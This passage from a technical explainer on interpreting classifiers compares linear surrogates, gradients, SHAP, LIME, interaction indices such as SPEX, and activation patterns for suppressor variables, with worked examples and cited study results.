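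The surrogate gives x2 a weight of 1 although x2 has no effect on any label. That weight reasonably describes the score, which rises from 1 to 3 when x2 is added to x1. But it would mislead a loan applicant who tried to change x2 when the decision depends only on the label. A surrogate fitted to the labels could give x2 a weight of zero, but it would hide x2's effect on the score.

Which linear form is better depends on how people use the classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues note that having contributions add up to the score is especially desirable when the score's numeric value matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

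Classifiers can also agree on a label while depending on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the SHAP explanations of different types of classifier on 20 datasets. When two classifiers made the same prediction for a case, their top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons and had no overlap in 8.0%. Even if a surrogate matches all of a classifier's labels, this is therefore weak evidence that it relies on the same features.

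### Sensitivity maps

Some brain-imaging researchers wanted a single map for a nonlinear classifier, which a gradient can't provide because it describes only one scan. Many of their classifiers used a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two scans are. Such a classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of the new scan's similarities to the training scans. The weights belong to training scans, not voxels, so there are no voxel weights to map. *Robust Automated Detection of Microstructural White Matter Degeneration in Alzheimer’s Disease* used sensitivity analysis for this reason.

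A *sensitivity map* averages the gradients over many scans. A signed map averages the slopes themselves, and a squared map averages their squares. Rasmussen and colleagues used squares to stop opposite signs from cancelling. In the two-feature classifier, the slope in x1 is 1 at two of the four inputs and 3 at the other two, and the slope in x2 is 0 at two inputs and 2 at the other two. The signed map is therefore (2, 1), which matches the weights of the least-squares surrogate, and the squared map is (5, 2). Neither map shows that each feature's effect depends on the other feature.

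Averaging loses more information when slopes have opposite signs. In the checkerboard experiment, we can code each side of the visual cortex as +1 if it is active and −1 if it is quiet. The product of the two numbers separates "both" and "neither" from "left" and "right". The product's slope with respect to one side equals the value of the other side, so it is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. For both sides, the signed map is therefore 0 and the squared map is 1.

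The cancellation comes from how the classes are defined as well as from the brain activity. When Rasmussen and colleagues treated the same four conditions as four separate classes, the signed maps from different halves of the volunteers correlated at 0.69 to 0.80. These correlations were close to the squared map's 0.81 and much higher than the 0.36 for signed maps when the conditions were merged into two classes.

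Their method of grouping scans with similar gradients recovered much of the lost information. In the merged class of "left" and "right" scans, one group's map gave "right" scans an average weight of 0.986 and "left" scans 0.004, although the labels didn't distinguish between them. The maps also resembled those from the four-class version. But this was a favorable test because the researchers had built each merged class from two known conditions. With real patients, nobody would know the number of groups in advance.

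The map also depends on which output the researcher differentiates. Baehrens and colleagues used the class probability, whereas Rasmussen and colleagues used its logarithm. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is the slope of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A map based on probabilities therefore mainly reflects the scans the classifier is unsure about.

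Researchers are still developing ways to map kernels back to voxels. *Nonlinear kernel-based fMRI activation detection* introduces an algorithm that measures each voxel's contribution to the kernel. When the kernel is linear, its results agree with those of earlier methods.

### How often do methods disagree?

Since the methods preserve different things, they often rank features differently for the same prediction. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) applied LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map from gradients inside an image network, to the same detections of parasites in blood. On average, the area that two methods both highlighted was 58% of the area that at least one highlighted. The average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The study was a small pilot, so these figures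 are rough.

An earlier comparison by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, covered six methods and four datasets. The results varied enormously:

- For a neural network trained on COMPAS, the criminal justice dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases.
- For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions.
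- For image patches, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.
- For individual pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

The pattern fits the framework of Han and colleagues. On COMPAS, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair gives slopes and the second gives contributions, which can rank features differently even for a linear classifier. Some of the measured disagreement therefore does not come from nonlinearity.

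In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, which both measure contributions from a baseline, gave very similar overall rankings of the channels in a recording. This agreement is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems, because the two methods share many assumptions.

For a linear score measured from a baseline of zero, gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP all give the same contributions. If their contributions differ, as with the totals of 5 and 3 at (1,1), the score cannot be linear between the baseline and the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between methods is informative about the classifier only to the extent that they share their baseline, neighborhood and other choices, which therefore seems too strong.

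Correlated features can also cause disagreement without any nonlinearity. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example in which a feature enters the model linearly, but its contribution still depends on how each method fills in missing features.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested whether explanation methods are biased toward particular tokens or positions. They trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, to classify random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no token or position carried useful information. They then used six methods to pick the most important token in each sequence. For ModernBERT on sequences of periods and commas, the gradient was strongly biased toward the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients was more even across positions but picked periods more often than commas.

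Kamp and colleagues argue that the methods must be partly responsible, because the model was the same. But a model trained on random labels still computes some function, and the slopes of that function could be steepest at the first token even if periods make the largest contributions. Both methods would then be describing the model correctly.

People who use these methods rarely have a principled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

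## What happens to interactions and curvature?

A linear model gives each feature a constant effect. In a nonlinear classifier, a feature's effect can depend on other features (an interaction) or change as the feature itself grows (curvature).

### Splitting a score into parts

The *functional ANOVA* decomposition (ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance") writes a score as a constant, plus a function of each feature, plus a function of each pair, and so on up to all the features together:

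f(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + …

The full sum reproduces the score exactly. The constant is the average score. A feature's own function is the average score at each of its values, minus the constant. A pair's function is the average score at each combination of the two features' values, minus the constant and both single-feature functions, which leaves only their joint effect.

For the two-feature classifier f = x1 + 2·x1·x2, with all four inputs equally common, the parts are:

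| Input | Score | Constant | Effect of x1 | Effect of x2 | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1,1) | 3 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The least-squares surrogate, −0.5 + 2·x1 + x2, leaves residuals of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 on the four scores. These match the last column exactly, so the surrogate captures everything except the interaction. When the features vary independently, as they do here, the variances of the parts add up to 1.5, with 1 from x1, 0.25 from x2 and 0.25 from the joint effect. The joint effect accounts for 1/6 of the total, which is why the surrogate's R² was 5/6.

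The size of an interaction depends on the reference, though. One can hold the other features at fixed values instead of averaging over them. With (0,0) as the fixed point, the constant is 0, x1 has an effect of 1, x2 has no effect of its own, and the joint effect is 2 at (1,1) and zero elsewhere. Both splits are correct, even though x2 does have an effect of its own under averaging.

### Exclusive-or

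In the worst case, the classes depend only on the interaction. In the checkerboard experiment, the product y = x1·x2 of two features, each coded as −1 or +1, determined the class. This is the exclusive-or function, so changing either feature alone always changes the label.

With all four inputs equally common, the least-squares weight of x1 is the average of y·x1, which is x1·x1·x2. Since x1·x1 is always 1, this equals the average of x2, which is zero. The weight of x2 and the constant are zero for the same reason. The best linear fit therefore outputs 0 for every input and has an R² of 0, even though the two features together determine every label. A zero weight in a global surrogate can mean that a feature never matters, or that it always matters but its effects in opposite directions cancel out.

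Explaining each input separately helps only partly. If a missing feature is equally likely to take either value, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 at (1,1), and −0.5 and −0.5 at (1,−1). So x1 = 1 counts in favor of the positive class in one explanation and against it in the other. A reader who sees only one explanation can't tell that the effect of x1 depends entirely on x2.

### How Shapley values divide an interaction

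Shapley values split each interaction, measured from the baseline, equally among the features in it. In the two-feature example, x1 alone adds 1, x2 alone adds 0 and their interaction adds another 2. Each feature gets half of the interaction, so the contributions are 1 + 1 = 2 for x1 and 0 + 1 = 1 for x2.

Dividing the interaction between the features makes it impossible to recover from the contributions alone. For example, the linear score 2·x1 + x2 has no interaction, and its contributions at (1,1) are 2 and 1. Subtracting 1 from this score whenever exactly one feature is present gives the two-feature classifier. Adding 100 instead gives a classifier that scores 102 at (1,0) and still scores 3 at (1,1). All three classifiers have the same Shapley values at (1,1).

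*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that Shapley values depend only on the *odd* part of the score. For any set of features, the odd part is half the difference between the score when only those features are present and the score when only the remaining ones are. The average of these two scores is the *even* part, which has no effect on Shapley values. The bonus of 100 goes equally to (1,0) and (0,1), which are each other's complements, so it is purely even and does not change the contributions.

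Some recent methods fit interactions and then discard them. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression, then converts the result back into ordinary Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues fit only odd terms. On a crime dataset with 101 features, their estimates had a mean squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.75 for an improved version of KernelSHAP that used about as many samples. Fitting interactions this way makes the Shapley values more accurate, but the values still don't show which part of a contribution came from an interaction.

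### How large is the error from curvature?

For a smooth score, Taylor's theorem limits the error of the tangent, which is the linear form that matches the score and its slope at the input. Suppose the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, is at most M in size in every direction within a distance r of the input. Then within that distance

error of the tangent ≤ M·r²/2

There is also a lower bound, which applies to every linear form no matter how someone fitted it. Suppose that along some line through the input, the second derivative is at least m (a positive number) for a distance r on both sides. Then on that stretch

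largest error of any linear form ≥ m·r²/4

largest error of any anchored linear form ≥ m·r²/2

This follows from adding the scores at the two ends of the stretch and subtracting twice the score in the middle. The result is zero for a linear form but at least m·r² for the classifier. The errors at the three points, combined the same way, must account for this difference, so at least one of them must be m·r²/4 or larger in size. Anchoring makes the middle error zero, so one of the ends must be off by at least m·r²/2.

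For example, take the score x² near x = 3, where the second derivative is 2. The tangent is 6·x − 9. At x = 2 and x = 4 it gives 3 and 15, but the true scores are 4 and 16, so it is off by 1, as the upper bound allows. The line 6·x − 8.5 is never off by more than 0.5 between 2 and 4, and no line does better, but it misses the score at 3 by 0.5. Within a distance of 0.1 from x = 3, the tangent's largest error is 0.01 and the best line's is 0.005. No anchored form beats the tangent here, and giving up anchoring only halves the largest error.

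Interactions are a kind of curvature too. The formula x1 + 2·x1·x2 is linear in each feature separately, so varying one feature at a time would show no curvature. But the formula curves along the diagonal, where both features change together. If both fall from 1 to 1 − t, the score is 3 − 5t + 2t², while the tangent gives 3 − 5t. The gap of 2t² is why the gradient's linear form was off by 2 at (0,0), where t = 1.

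ReLU networks don't have a second derivative where two linear regions meet. If the slope changes by k at the input, the same three-point argument shows that any linear form is off by at least k·r/4 somewhere within a distance r. Halving r halves this lower bound, whereas for a smooth curve the bound would fall to a quarter.

### Additive models with pairwise terms

One way to preserve curvature is to use a *generalized additive model*, which adds up a separate function of each feature, where each function can have any shape. *Open your black box classifier* (Lisboa, 2023) contrasts this with the common practice of dividing a feature into bins so that a linear model can use it. If the bins are decades of age, the model treats a person of 39 as more similar to someone of 30 than to someone of 40.

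Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2023), in *How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data*, apply the functional ANOVA decomposition to an existing classifier's logit and keep only the functions of one or two features. They calculate each function either by holding the other features at their medians or by averaging over the training data. They then treat the functions as new features and use a lasso logistic regression to choose a few of them and set their weights. The resulting model is linear in these functions, which are curves for one feature and surfaces for two, instead of in the original features.

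The method was tested on a neural network, a support vector machine and gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees). The table gives the test-data AUC for each classifier and for the additive model extracted from it by measuring each feature's effect with the other features held at their medians.

| Dataset | Neural network | Its additive model | Support vector machine | Its additive model | Boosted trees | Their additive model |
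|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.817 | 0.884 | 0.816 | 0.847 |
| Credit risk | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.793 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Space shuttle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The models extracted from the neural network were short, with 5 functions for diabetes, 12 out of a possible 300 for credit risk and 3 for the shuttle. The diabetes model had no functions of two inputs. Walters and colleagues conclude that making the models interpretable did not reduce accuracy, since none of the differences was statistically significant. But the credit test set had only 300 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the neural network ran from 0.758 to 0.872, so a moderate loss could easily have failed to reach significance.

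These AUCs also measure how well each model predicts the true outcomes, not how closely it matches the classifier it came from. On the diabetes data, the support vector machine had an AUC of 0.817 and its additive model 0.884, so the two can't have ranked the patients in the same order. The additive model is the better classifier, but the difference makes it a poor description of the original. The results support using these models as replacements more than as explanations.

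Curved effects and interactions take more work to read than weights. In the credit model, the risk first falls and then rises with the amount borrowed, so the reader needs a graph. The joint effect of amount and duration is a surface, and it lowers the risk when both are high.

Lisboa, who also worked on the extraction method, argues that pairwise terms are enough for tabular data because such data are noisy. In an artificial test where the true probability of the class was x7·x8·x9, the models extracted from the neural network reached AUCs of 0.821 and 0.828 without a three-way term, compared with 0.836 for the best possible classifier. This seems to support the argument, but the test was easier than it looks because the logit is close to the logarithm for small probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so most of the interaction disappears when the score is a logit. An exclusive-or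 doesn't disappear in this way, and on a noisy version of it, the neural network's additive model kept a single pairwise function and reached an AUC of 0.672, about the same as the best possible classifier.

### Interaction indices

To explain a single prediction, one can report contributions for groups of features as well as for individual ones. For a pair, the starting point is

score with both − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

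In the two-feature example this is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2, the full interaction. With more features, the result depends on which other features are present, so an *interaction index* averages over the possible sets of them. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such averages. The Shapley interaction index gives each set size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf interaction index weights every set equally.

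These indices give different values when an interaction involves more than three features. For a classifier that scores 1 when four features are all present and 0 otherwise, the Shapley index gives each of the six pairs 1/3, and the Banzhaf index gives each 1/4. The Shapley–Taylor index, limited to pairs, gives each 1/6, so that they add up to the score. Reporting pairs therefore restores part of what a linear form loses, but it again requires choosing how to divide the credit.

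Applying an ordinary attribution method twice does not reliably separate a feature's own effect from its interactions. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) shows this with the score x1 + x1·x2². At (1,1), x1 adds 1 by itself and 1 together with x2. Gradient times input gives x1 a contribution of 2, and applying it again to that contribution credits the full 2 to x1 alone.

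### Finding interactions in language models

A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words and 161,700 triples, so trying every combination soon becomes impossible. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that only a few combinations usually matter. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", linear methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, which is misleading because the effect comes from the two words together.

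SPEX masks words and records how the model's score changes. It describes the score with *Fourier coefficients*, one for each combination of words. For features coded −1 and +1, these coefficients are the sizes of the ANOVA parts. In the rescaled two-feature classifier from the NIMO example, 1 + z1 + 0.5·z2 + 0.5·z1·z2, the last coefficient, 0.5, is the size of the interaction between z1 and z2.

SPEX finds the large coefficients using techniques from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals. It chooses masks that group the coefficients, so that the model's scores give only each group's sum. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one of them. SPEX then shifts the masks in a planned way. Each shift flips a coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words the coefficient involves, so the pattern of flips identifies that combination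 of words.

Kang and colleagues measured fidelity by R² on randomly masked versions of each text. The tasks were judging film reviews and answering questions from the HotpotQA and DROP datasets. The pairs column shows a surrogate that includes every pair of features, where this was feasible.

| Task and length | LIME | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
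| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | – | 0.55 |

Interactions recover much of the lost fidelity in short texts but much less in long ones. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, LIME left 0.33 of the variation unexplained, and SPEX recovered 0.26 of the missing 0.33. For the longest reviews, SPEX recovered only 0.12 of the missing 0.41. This may be partly because the number of masks rose only slowly with length, to about 43,000 for the longest texts.

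SHAP had an R² of −17.31 on the longest reviews, far worse than always guessing the average. But the test is unfair to SHAP because random masking removes about half the words, whereas KernelSHAP must match the model on the full text and the fully masked one. LIME also concentrates on texts close to the original. These figures measure how well each surrogate predicts the model's output for heavily damaged texts, which is not what most people want explained.

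Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model calls about tenfold. They noticed that when a combination of words matters, smaller combinations of the same words usually matter too. Because boosted trees learn this pattern well, the researchers fitted them to the model's outputs on masked inputs and read the interactions from the trees. These surrogates were about 15% to 25% more faithful than linear ones. More data improved the linear surrogates only up to a point, as one would expect if the remaining error comes from interactions. But the trees did worse in simulations where combinations mattered without their smaller parts, and exclusive-or is an interaction of this kind.

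Thies and colleagues' method calculates interaction indices from trees much faster, and its errors were lower than ProxySPEX's across 54 datasets. They can also correct for the difference between the trees and the real model, but the correction gets noisier for larger groups of features. With n features, their bound on its variance grows in proportion to n for pairs and n² for triples. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features.

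Trees can also replace the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit a decision tree around the input, then soften its sharp splits and tune them to match the classifier. They report consistently higher fidelity than with LIME's usual surrogates, though the method takes more computation. A reader can follow the tree's rules to a prediction, but no longer has one weight per feature that applies throughout the neighborhood.

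### Can people read the interactions?

The perfect fit for the shortest reviews, those of at most 15 words, took an average of 370 terms. Reviews of more than 1,000 words took about 82, but the fit was worse. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 terms were enough to preserve their surrogates' fidelity on two tasks. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which uses a different method, typically finds 50 to 150 interactions per input. These include "and" interactions, where several words must occur together, and "or" interactions, where any one of them is enough.

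A few strong interactions can still be informative. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. This interpretation is plausible, but Kang and colleagues didn't test it by changing those words together.

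In a simple test, Llama 3.2 3B was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in a sentence about not having stretched, although that sentence should have made the right answer easier. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

Human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, and SPEX's top interactions matched those sentences better than other interaction methods' did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations were a flat list, so they can confirm that SPEX found the right pieces of text but not that it combined them in a way that makes sense to a person.

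## Does a large weight mean that the feature is related to the class?

An accurate classifier can give a large weight to a feature that is unrelated to the class, even when the classifier has no interactions and its linear form is exact.

### Features that cancel noise

Haufe and colleagues show this with two measurement channels. Channel x1 picks up a signal s, which differs between the classes, plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Channel x2 picks up only the disturbance:

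x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The best score is x1 − x2, because the disturbance cancels out and leaves exactly s. The weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although x2 alone cannot predict the class. A feature like x2 is a *suppressor variable*, which is unrelated to the class but helps a model remove noise from another feature.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another of their examples, x1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and x2 only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1, which raises the correlation between its score and the class to 0.92.

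*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical case. Suppose a disease changes the level of a marker whose normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A classifier is more accurate if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a weight. A doctor who sees that weight might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

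Forcing most weights to zero doesn't solve the problem. The classifier may be less accurate without the suppressor, so the suppressor can be among the few features that remain.

### From weights to activation patterns

The weights describe how to combine the channels to recover the signal. Haufe and colleagues instead calculate how strongly the recovered signal appears in each channel. They write each feature as

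xj = aj·g + noise

where g is the linear model's score. The list of numbers aj is the *activation pattern*. To find it, subtract the average from every feature and from the score, and assume that the noise is uncorrelated with the score. The derivation then has three steps:

1. Multiply both sides by g and average over the data. The noise term disappears, which leaves Cov(xj, g) = aj·Var(g).
2. Replace g with the weighted sum it stands for. Cov(xj, g) becomes the sum of Cov(xj, xk)·wk over all features k.
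3. Divide by Var(g).

In matrix form, with Σ as the covariance matrix of the features, the result is

a = Σ·w / Var(g)

For the two channels, suppose s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1. Then x1 has a variance of 2, x2 has a variance of 1, their covariance is 1, and the score has a variance of 1. The pattern is

a1 = 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1

a2 = 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0

The weights (1, −1) have become the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x1 contains the signal. If the features were uncorrelated and had equal variances, the pattern would be proportional to the weights, and people could interpret the weights directly. Haufe and colleagues note that the channels in brain recordings are almost always correlated.

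A pattern can be calculated for any linear model, but it shows which features contain the signal only if the model has extracted the signal well. Suppose a classifier subtracts too little of x2, with weights of 1 and −0.5. Its score is s + 0.5·d, and the pattern becomes (1.2, 0.4), so x2 appears to contain some signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. The pattern is also based on covariance, so it can miss nonlinear relationships.

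For a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the class, which researchers could calculate without training a classifier. In this case the transformation removes a source of error, but it adds nothing to an analysis of one feature at a time.

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels. The classifiers' activation patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, while the weights correlated with it at 0.44 to 0.76. The covariance between each channel and the class did as well as the activation patterns. The simulated data were a linear mixture of signal and noise, as the method assumes.

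Brain researchers still use the transformation. In *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, Giubergia, Mascheretti and colleagues (2026) applied it to a linear classifier that distinguishes children with dyslexia from typical readers by the connections between their brain regions.

### What attribution methods do with a suppressor

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived what common explanation methods return for a classifier with two features, one related to the class and one, the suppressor, unrelated to it. The noise in the two features is normally distributed with correlation c. The best classifier is linear, and its weight on the suppressor is −c·s1/s2 times its weight on the other feature, where s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise. The suppressor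 therefore has a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated.

The gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance all assign importance to the suppressor. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the classifier becomes. Activation patterns assign the suppressor zero importance, and so does FIRM, which measures how much the average score varies with a feature's value.

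Wilming and colleagues point out that the methods that correctly give zero all use the correlations in the training data, but using those correlations doesn't guarantee a correct zero. Suppose s = 1 and d = 2 in the two-channel example, so the channel values are 3 and 2 and the score is 1. If SHAP fills in missing features independently and the features average zero, the contributions are 3 and −2.

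SHAP can instead fill in a missing feature using cases that match the known one. If s and d are normally distributed, the expected score is 1.5 when only x1 = 3 is known, because on average half of that reading is signal, and 0 when only x2 is known. Averaging over both orders gives contributions of 1.25 for x1 and −0.25 for x2. The suppressor's contribution is smaller but not zero, because learning that the disturbance is 2 lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 1.

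*Scrutinizing XAI* found similar results on 64-pixel images. It measured how well each method separated class-related pixels from the rest, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a strong signal, activation patterns scored close to 1, while LIME's median stayed around 0.6. The classifiers were linear, so LIME's errors did not come from approximating a nonlinear score. However, the test counts any importance given to a suppressor as an error, which is a choice about what an explanation should show.

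### Suppressors in a nonlinear classifier

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, combine a suppressor with exclusive-or. Two independent signals, s1 and s2, determine the class, which is positive if they have the same sign and negative otherwise. The classifier receives three features:

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

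The best score is (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. Its gradient is (s2, s1, s1 − s2), so the suppressor x3 has a weight of zero only if the two signals are equal. At s1 = 1 and s2 = −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor has the largest weight, whatever the value of d.

In the exclusive-or problem, no feature is related to the class on its own, so checking the features one at a time can't distinguish x1 and x2, which contain the signals, from the suppressor.

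Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, instead calculates an activation pattern for a local surrogate:

1. Describe every input by the same features, such as pixels or image patches.
2. Fit a linear surrogate around the input being explained, using LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient method.
3. Apply the surrogate's weights to real training inputs and record its output for each one.
4. Give training inputs more influence the closer they are to the input being explained.
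5. For each feature, fit a line that predicts the feature from the surrogate's output. The slope is the feature's importance. A penalty keeps the slopes stable when there is little data.

In step 5, the surrogate's output replaces the true class label because the aim is to explain the classifier rather than the task. In the example, if d also has a variance of 1 and all training inputs count equally, the gradient (−1, 1, 2) becomes the pattern (−1, 1, 0), where the suppressor's entry is 0.

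Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that this works with any weighting that depends only on distance, but their derivation uses the covariance of the whole dataset, and step 4 changes the covariance. If the weighting follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the pattern is proportional to (−1, 1, 1), so the suppressor counts as much as each of the other two features. With a standard deviation of 10, it counts only about 2% as much. As the neighborhood shrinks, the pattern approaches the original gradient. PatternLocal therefore has to include fairly distant inputs to remove a suppressor, which makes the explanation less local.

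### Tests of PatternLocal

XAI-TRIS is a benchmark of artificial images in which the class-related pixels are known. Each image contains a T-shaped figure, an L-shaped figure or both on a noisy background. In the exclusive-or version, the class depends on whether the two figures are both bright, both dark or one of each. In another version, the figures move and rotate from image to image. The noise is either independent in each pixel or smoothed across the image. Smoothing creates suppressors because the background pixels then share some of the noise that covers the figures.

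On the exclusive-or images, PatternLocal's importance maps were clearly closer to the true figures than those of the other methods. With moving figures, PatternLocal also did best when the noise was independent. When the noise was smoothed, it still beat the other explanation methods, but two simple edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, did as well or better. These filters find sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier, so they cannot explain how it works. Their success shows that a method can do well on this test just by finding outlines.

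The comparison also favors PatternLocal, which had more settings to adjust than the other methods. The researchers chose settings, such as the size of the neighborhood, by comparing maps with the correct answers on separate images. People who want to explain a real classifier don't have the correct answers, so they can't choose settings this way.

In their other test, a network classified artificial lesions in brain scans as regular or irregular in shape. The table shows how far the importance lay from the true lesions (lower is better) and what share of it fell outside them.

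| Method | Distance, all importance | Distance, only values above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, only values above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal did only slightly better than LIME, and worse than the edge filter and integrated gradients, when all values were included. It had the smallest distance only when the researchers kept just the highest values, which they consider more realistic because people usually look at the most important areas. Even then, most of its importance fell outside the lesions, partly because it scored whole patches that did not match the lesions' outlines. Integrated gradients placed a smaller share of its importance outside the lesions, but its results varied greatly between scans.

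PatternLocal also needs training images that line up. It measures how a patch varies across images, which makes sense only if the patch shows roughly the same thing in all of them. Standardized medical scans often meet this condition, but ordinary photographs usually don't.

### Importance that follows visible edges

The edge filters' success raises the question of whether other importance maps also mainly reflect what stands out in an image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images in one condition, on half of the images of each animal in another, and on no images in the third.

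The networks trained with the uneven watermark relied on it, as their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was unrelated to the class. Yet five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and relevance propagation, highlighted the watermark for all the networks, even those that had never seen it in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance they assigned to that area, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been related to the class in training.

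This may be partly due to how contributions are calculated. With a black baseline, for example, integrated gradients tends to give bright areas large contributions. Clark and colleagues found that watermarks received much less importance when smaller numbers represented brighter pixels, which fits this explanation. They also ignored the sign of each contribution, so their measure could not show whether the watermark pushed the score towards "dog". The results are still a strong reason not to conclude that a network has learned to use a watermark as a shortcut just because the watermark is highlighted.

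### What the classifier uses and what the data contain

A suppressor's weight correctly describes what the classifier uses. In the two-channel example, the score depends on x2. If that sensor broke and always read zero, the score would become s + d and the classifier would make more mistakes. A reader could see this risk from the weights (1, −1) but not from the pattern (1, 0). An engineer who maintains the classifier therefore needs the weights. Haufe and colleagues' surgeon has to know where the signal comes from, which requires the pattern.

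Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, go further and argue that it helps researchers when a classifier uses features unrelated to the class. They propose calling these "features that provide brain state context". If a feature improves the prediction but is unrelated to the class on its own, it must influence other measured features or share a cause with them. Analysing one feature at a time would miss this connection.

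It is less clear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) took recordings from electrodes inside one patient's brain during rest and split them into two made-up conditions. They added an artificial signal to one condition, varying its strength and the number of electrodes that received it, from 2 to all 38. They trained two types of linear classifier and checked whether electrodes without the signal got high weights.

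Both classifiers sometimes ranked such electrodes highly when the signal was weak, but these false alarms disappeared when it was strong. In most cases, an electrode without the signal was unlikely to be among the ten highest. Testing each electrode separately also produced false alarms, mainly with strong signals. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights are sometimes a reliable guide to where the signal is, although it is hard to know when.

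This is useful evidence against treating every large weight as suspect, but it has limits. If most electrodes receive the signal, few are left to cause false alarms, but in real recordings of this kind typically only 2% to 20% of electrodes respond to a given condition. The researchers also did not vary the strength of the noise correlations between electrodes, and these correlations create suppressors.

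### Neither weights nor patterns prove causes

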